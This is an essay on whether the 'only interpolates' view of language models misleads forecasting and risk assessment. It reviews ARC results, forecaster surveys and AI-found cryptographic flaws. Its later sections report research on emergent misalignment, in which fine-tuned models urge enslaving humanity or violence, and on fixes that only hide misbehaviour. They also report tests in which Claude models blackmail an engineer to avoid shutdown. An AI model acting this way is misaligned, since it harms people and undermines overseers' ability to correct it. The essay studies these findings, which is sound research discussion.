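A well-known prediction about language models had the same structure. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows the object moves too, but he believed no text explained this, so even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, users were getting correct answers about whether the object would move from GPT-3.5, which was trained on text and code.

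LeCun's inference was valid, since no model can learn information from text that doesn't contain it, but he was wrong about what the text contains. People seldom write that objects move with tables, but they often write about waiters carrying trays, passengers on trains and drinks that spill when somebody bumps the furniture. A model can learn the rule from these examples even if no sentence states it. To show that the information was missing, he would have had to rule out every indirect way of learning it from the text, and nobody knows how to do that for a training set of trillions of words.

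His broader prediction from 2023, that human-level AI is decades away, is still open, and inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* lists it as pending.

### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

Chollet took more care than most sceptics to make his view testable. In his original ARC puzzles, published in 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little. LLMs that answered directly did badly, as he expected.

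In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on these puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, and attributed this to a kind of search through possible chains of reasoning. He had long recommended combining deep learning with search, so he could fairly say that he had been criticizing models without it. A year later, the foundation that runs the tests, ARC Prize (2025), ranked reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" but maintained that general intelligence would need new ideas. Chollet had changed his mind about what the leading systems could do, but not really about what fitted curves can do without search. His earlier view is hard to score as a forecast because he had set no date.

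His foundation has since released two harder versions. The third version has no example grids and puts the system into small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal. Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* described the first version as looking solved at the top end by March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers early results on the third version, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the results the foundation released on 4 December.

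| Version | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | Close to solved |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, spring 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

ARC-AGI-3 has two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while in the other, the surrounding software preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. The choice of setup makes a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup.

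In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* explained that the benchmark's games require "fluid" intelligence, which AI struggles with. Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same model scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. Limited memory therefore explains part of what looked like a lack of ability.

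Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws the opposite lesson from GPT-6 Astra's September results, which were 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. The harness explains the gap between these two scores, but it can't explain most of the progress, because OpenAI's score in the standard setup had risen from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

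### Marcus's bets

That shorthand pleased Marcus, who has argued for almost a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is. He deserves some credit for naming something that turned out to matter. But people who cite his older argument to say what trained models can't do must now account for a trained model that writes such symbols for itself.

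Marcus has also bet money on his views. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by then. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. The 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

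The bet is still open, and it tests general ability better than it tests interpolation. Marcus wins if AI manages only seven of the ten tasks, even if they include the Nobel-calibre discovery and the three failures are a novel, a screenplay and an obituary. A win for him would therefore not show that interpolation had stopped models from doing anything new.

He also made a shorter-range prediction in 2025, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Jessica Taylor, who scores dated forecasts each year, judged him correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, with reading comprehension perhaps the only task within reach. Many optimists on the same list did much worse. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Someone else predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, but the best score was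 37.2%. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which proved about eight months too early. Taylor warns that people who make bold short-range predictions tend to be those who expect a lot, so the list overstates how optimistic forecasters are in general.

Marcus predicted AI's progress in mathematics poorly. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in July 2025 that AI would soon make dramatic progress there, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months later.

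These cases suggest a pattern, though they are too few to establish it. The sceptics did well when they said that a broad set of practical abilities would not arrive within a year, and badly when they said that a particular ability was out of reach. The belief that models only interpolate doesn't explain this difference very well. Anyone with ordinary caution about how long products take to become reliable would have made the same correct forecasts.

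### How forecasters did as groups

A handful of famous predictions can mislead, because people remember the embarrassing ones. Todd (2026) compares whole groups of forecasters over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

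The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. That was 28 years too late, even though the respondents knew very well how the systems worked. Cautious forecasts were more accurate on other questions. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

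Todd also scores his own forecast. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027, partly because he hadn't expected models to do so well so soon on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving such problems and "having genuinely novel insights". This second reason is close to the interpolation argument, although he doesn't use the word, and it contributed to a forecast he calls "woefully off". It's the clearest case here of the idea affecting someone's forecast. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, so the idea can mislead people who aren't sceptics.

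The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
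| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, while the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen people gave and found that many who got Cybench wrong had cited the tasks' difficulty instead of continuing the existing trend.

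The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent "truly novel threat vectors". Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but the rating could also rise without any such invention if models gave enough help to people with only basic training, and that is what happened.

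Neither review has data on who held the interpolation view, so neither can show how much it harms forecasts. Superforecasters may have predicted progress that was too slow because they expect most trends to fade, and the surveyed researchers may have just given a round number of decades. Epoch AI's data come closest to a test. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later. The later group's forecasts scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Half of the 421 respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the survey probably included few people who thought that interpolation would stop progress altogether. A proper test would involve asking forecasters beforehand what they think models can't do and why, and then comparing their errors.

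### The case for the label

Defenders of the label can argue that it is mainly useful as a warning about test scores. A model whose training data included the test may score well without having learned the skill, like a student who copies the answer key. Chollet's warning about training on millions of similar puzzles applies here too. The opposite mistake to the redescription fallacy is also common. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes the tendency to assume that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. Remembering that models learn from examples helps people resist that assumption.

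ARC provides good evidence for this defence. The puzzle files store each colour as a number, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models used the right colours without being told which number stood for which colour, a strong sign that ARC puzzles were in their training data. Chollet (2026) calls this problem "knowledge-dependent overfitting" in *ARC Prize 2025*. In spring 2026, when the first version of ARC already looked solved, leading models scored below 1% on the third, so the earlier success did not reflect a general ability to handle new problems.

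The warning was correct about what the scores showed at the time, but as a forecast it held for only about five months, until GPT-6 Astra passed 60%. Knowing that a score overstates a model's ability helps someone decide whether to rely on the model today, but it doesn't show how fast that ability is growing.

A sceptic who discounts a model's successes because the test may resemble the training data should be equally ready to discount failures that come from the test setup. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument that a model lacks an ability because it fails on some version of a task. The failure is evidence that the ability is missing, but it may have another cause. Many models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. The error reflects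 the form of their input more than their ability to count. The memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 were a similar case.

A critic can also give the warning without the label, by saying that the test questions may have been in the training data. A tester can check this by writing new questions or keeping the old ones secret, whereas "it's just interpolation" doesn't identify which questions to check.

### Forecasting from trends

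The main alternative is to measure progress and extend the trend in past scores. This is literal extrapolation, and it can go wrong in the same way as using the morning's thermometer readings to estimate the temperature at 10 p.m. Past scores don't determine future ones, so the forecaster has to supply an inductive bias by choosing what kind of curve to draw.

If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% two years after the first score, while one who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32%. Todd says he made the first forecaster's mistake, not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Progress had also sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster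 trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

The choice of growth rate matters just as much. In one forecast that Taylor lists, the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 170 days. That is a 20-fold increase in two years, compared with a fourfold increase if the doubling time were a year.

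Trends also change. Forecasters in the Epoch AI survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, often because they assumed it would double or triple as before. Actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because they expected a quick climb towards the top, but scores stopped at about 81%.

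Even so, a trend is usually the better place to start. It gives a number and a date, so the forecaster finds out how wrong the prediction was and can adjust, as Todd did by the end of 2025. A label mostly leads to a forecast of "not yet" or "never", and people can repeat "not yet" for years without learning anything from it. But trends cover only what somebody has measured, and the label's defenders are right to press this point. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code, so an accurate forecast of the score can still be a poor guide to what the model will be useful for. Forecasters can reasonably use the trend to predict the score, then consider the sceptics' warning when judging how useful a model with that score will be.

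A sceptic can also make forecasts, by naming a task and giving it a much lower probability than the trend suggests. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows one workable format. It sets an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, including mathematics and game design, and gives the easier one an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of the year and the harder one 20%.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. This would be a good opportunity to test whether trained models can only recombine what they know. If so, their scores should stay near the bottom for much longer than they did on ARC-AGI-3. Sceptics who expect this could predict now how long the scores will stay there.

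## Whether the label helps or misleads risk assessment

People also use the label to judge how dangerous AI is. The reassuring argument runs:

1. Trained models only interpolate.
2. A system that only interpolates cannot create new dangers.
3. So the risk from these models is small.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument, though they call the ability extrapolation. They conclude that the abilities of LLMs are "predictable, controllable", and that "fears of uncontrollable emergence of agency are allayed". They also worry that talk of existential threats and deception could stifle research. Their conclusion is narrower than the one above because it concerns models unexpectedly becoming agents. They accept that models can spread biases found in web text. People who say "it's only interpolation" to dismiss a risk often leave out such limits.

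The argument needs two assumptions. One is that interpolating systems can't create new dangers, and the other is that only new dangers matter.

### Harm from known methods

Suppose a fraudster writes 20 personalised letters a day and fools 1% of recipients, or one person every five days. With a model that writes 20,000 letters of the same quality a day, the fraudster would fool 200 people a day. The method is the same and every letter may be a blend of old ones, but the fraudster does far more harm because each letter takes much less work.

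Models can also make up for a lack of skill, which is why OpenAI raised its rating of weapons risk.

Computer security has the same problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries, the code that other programs use for encryption. The flaws in those libraries were programming mistakes, not faults in the underlying mathematics. Attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades, so a model can do damage this way without a new kind of attack.

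Known defences against known dangers reduce the risk only partly, even when defenders use the same models. A company that finds a flaw first can fix it, but people still have to check each report and repair the software, and Anthropic says they are struggling to keep up with the number of flaws that models find.

### A new attack from known parts

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme for checking that a message came from its apparent sender. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard that would resist quantum computers.

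HAWK disguises a highly structured lattice, which is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. According to The Hacker News (2026), the cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the number of dimensions an attacker faces. They had not found a symmetry that worked against HAWK, but the model did.

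Several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea too early, and another worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The expected number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's code takes less than four hours on a 96-core server. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

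The attack affected no system in use, and NIST runs its competition partly to find such flaws before a design comes into use. The case is therefore evidence of an ability that could cause harm, not of actual harm. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw in a system that people already rely on.

The attack's novelty is debatable. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. According to the article, a person reached similar results later that week. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and that it extends well-known tools. He finds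 this especially concerning because AI is good at applying known tools thoroughly.

One could fairly call the attack recombination, but it was also new, and it ended HAWK's chances of becoming a standard. A risk assessor needs to know whether an attack works and how many people could produce one like it, much more than whether its parts are original.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

A model can also become dangerous through the way it generalises, even if nobody sets out to misuse it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which *Nature* published in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant answered requests for code with code that had security flaws.

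According to a Japanese summary of the study by Nature Asia (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, as intended. But on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions others, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly.

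Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they trained models on nearly identical insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The effect therefore apparently depended on the intention that the examples implied.

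The 20% figure applies to the chosen questions, not to ordinary use. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates depend heavily on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. They built a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour and applied it to eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, leaving out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same requests with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. This is good evidence that the bad answers in the training data cause the effect, although they trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

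They also found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Some attempted fixes only hide the problem, so a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when the prompt contains certain cues.

Researchers disagree about why the misalignment spreads so far. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a pattern of internal activity. The pattern was present before fine-tuning and is shared across four unrelated subjects. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. Other researchers put more weight on the context implied by the examples or on the training process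 itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that these explanations are hard to compare because the evidence for each comes from different models and data.

If the persona explanation is right, the model may still have been interpolating. Its answers were far from the insecure code but probably close to other text in its original training data, which presumably includes many villains and hostile machines. Even so, a model that can only blend what it has learned can still act like a villain, and a developer who checks only the fine-tuning examples may not expect it to.

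"Predictable" is therefore too strong a word, though better prediction may be possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Knowing that the model interpolates would not have been enough to make those predictions.

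### When a lesson fails to spread

Good behaviour learned in training often carries over to new situations less than developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how older Claude models behaved in fictional tests. In one test, a model about to be shut down learns of an engineer's affair and can use it to blackmail him.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations like those in three misalignment tests. Across the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate audits, so it risked making a model look safer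 than it was.

A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked better. Three million tokens of it improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the more direct examples, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Claude didn't do a final rewrite of the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), the misalignment rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

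These successes took a lot of work to find. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, and now works partly on predicting how training will affect alignment.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public tests could already measure all ten problems, which probably made them easier to fix.

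What a model learned earlier also matters. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical alignment fine-tuning if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

How far a learned behaviour spreads beyond the training examples depends on the behaviour, the form of the examples and the model's earlier training. Training on insecure code changed answers about philosophy, while thousands of examples of declining to misbehave had only a small effect on very similar tests. The claim that a model "only interpolates" is wrong about the insecure code if it means that learned behaviour stays close to the examples, and wrong about the refusals if it means that learned behaviour spreads reliably to similar cases.

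### Failures under changed conditions

The label is most useful as a reminder that a model may fail when conditions change, and in medicine or driving such a failure can kill people. Freeborn notes that models may fail catastrophically in new settings if they are accurate only within the narrow range covered by their training data.

Suppose a model reads 95% of scans from common machines correctly but only 60% of scans from a new type of machine, which produced 2% of the test scans. Its overall score is 94.3%, which hides the problem. At a clinic that has only the new type, the model will be wrong 40% of the time. A driving system trained mainly in dry weather could have a similar problem with snow.

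Kutasov and colleagues measured a failure of this kind in safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough when people mostly used models for chat, but in the blackmail test the model could act by itself, for example by sending emails. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that accidentally encouraged bad behaviour. Because of this gap, the model reverted to behaviour learned from its original training data, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

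Two further results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the safety training was tied to that name. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the chat exercises, the model improved slightly but noticeably faster on the tests, although the exercises never required the tools.

The sceptics' warning would have been useful here, but it doesn't support the reassuring argument, because a model that works only in familiar conditions is more dangerous to use elsewhere. The warning is more useful when sceptics name the condition that has changed, such as a new scanner or patient group, because a hospital can then test the model under that condition.

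### Confusing the training objective with the deployed system

Slogans can also lead people to assess the wrong thing. Lin describes six common misconceptions about LLMs and the distinctions each one blurs. People who call an LLM "just autocomplete" confuse the training objective of predicting the next token with the deployed system, which may also include further training, stored memory and tools. Lin also criticises the opposite habit of treating models as minds with beliefs and desires because they write fluently.

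The suggested remedy is to describe a system's abilities together with its tools, the software around the model and the method for choosing among outputs. For example, a test of single replies without tools would probably have missed the ability shown in the HAWK attack.

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so the idea that it adds a removable safety filter to a neutral core is another misconception. Lin advises developers to check for unwanted changes after fine-tuning, and emergent misalignment is a good reason to do so. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code should also test it on questions unrelated to code.

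Lin finds the same confusions in academic publishers' AI policies as of April 2026. Two publishers warn that LLMs may have incomplete knowledge because their training data stop at a certain date, although a deployed system may be able to look up newer information. Both also warn that LLMs may reproduce large chunks of existing text, which Lin thinks draws attention away from more common problems, such as paraphrasing a source or borrowing its argument without credit. Both publishers also state that LLMs are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

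Lin analyzes the wording of the policies and does not measure whether they led to worse decisions. Some of the sentences are reasonable as warnings. The statement about creative and critical thinking is the least useful, because it does not specify a task that a system could pass or fail.

### From a label to a testable claim

An assessor who believes that a model can't do something dangerous should put the belief in a form that a test could prove wrong. This means naming the task, the system, its tools, the effort allowed and the expected result. Before the HAWK attack, someone might have said, "It only interpolates, so it can't find new weaknesses in cryptography." A testable version would have been:

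| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Find a cheaper way to recover a secret key for HAWK-256 |
| System | Claude Mythos Preview, with several copies working together |
| Tools | Python, the mathematics program Sage and published papers |
| Effort | 60 hours, $100,000 and one researcher who is not a lattice expert |
| Expected result | No attack that needs far fewer than 2⁶⁴ operations |

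The attack needed about 2³⁸ operations, so this claim would have been false. It would still have been more useful than the label, because everyone could have seen exactly which belief was wrong. It would also have been easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether the recovered key produces valid signatures.

Assessors can easily give a model too little time and prompting to show what it can do. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve attacks on weakened versions of AES, a very widely used cipher. In the first runs, the model replied that the task was too hard, and an assessor who stopped there would have recorded that it couldn't do it. After several short messages urging it to look for new ideas and a few more days of work, the model found a way to make the best attack on one weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still far from practical. Two researchers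 then needed nearly a month to be confident the method was correct, so assessors also have to allow time to check the answers.

The number of tries also matters. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on average once in 200 independent tries. An assessor who makes 100 tries has about a 61% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has more than a 99% chance of getting at least one. Even 100 failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3%. The claim should therefore allow for at least as many tries as a realistic attacker could make, especially if the attacker can easily recognise a success.

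A claim that a system can't do something is only about its abilities. The original GPT-4o could presumably have written the harmful answers in Betley and colleagues' study, but it didn't until they fine-tuned it. Assessors therefore need a separate claim about how often a system behaves harmfully, under stated conditions and after any fine-tuning.

A claim that a model can't do something should also include a date. Anthropic says that within a year, language models went from being unable to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed in years of review. One system's failure on a test is weak evidence that its successor will fail, and giving the same model a new tool can make the result out of date.
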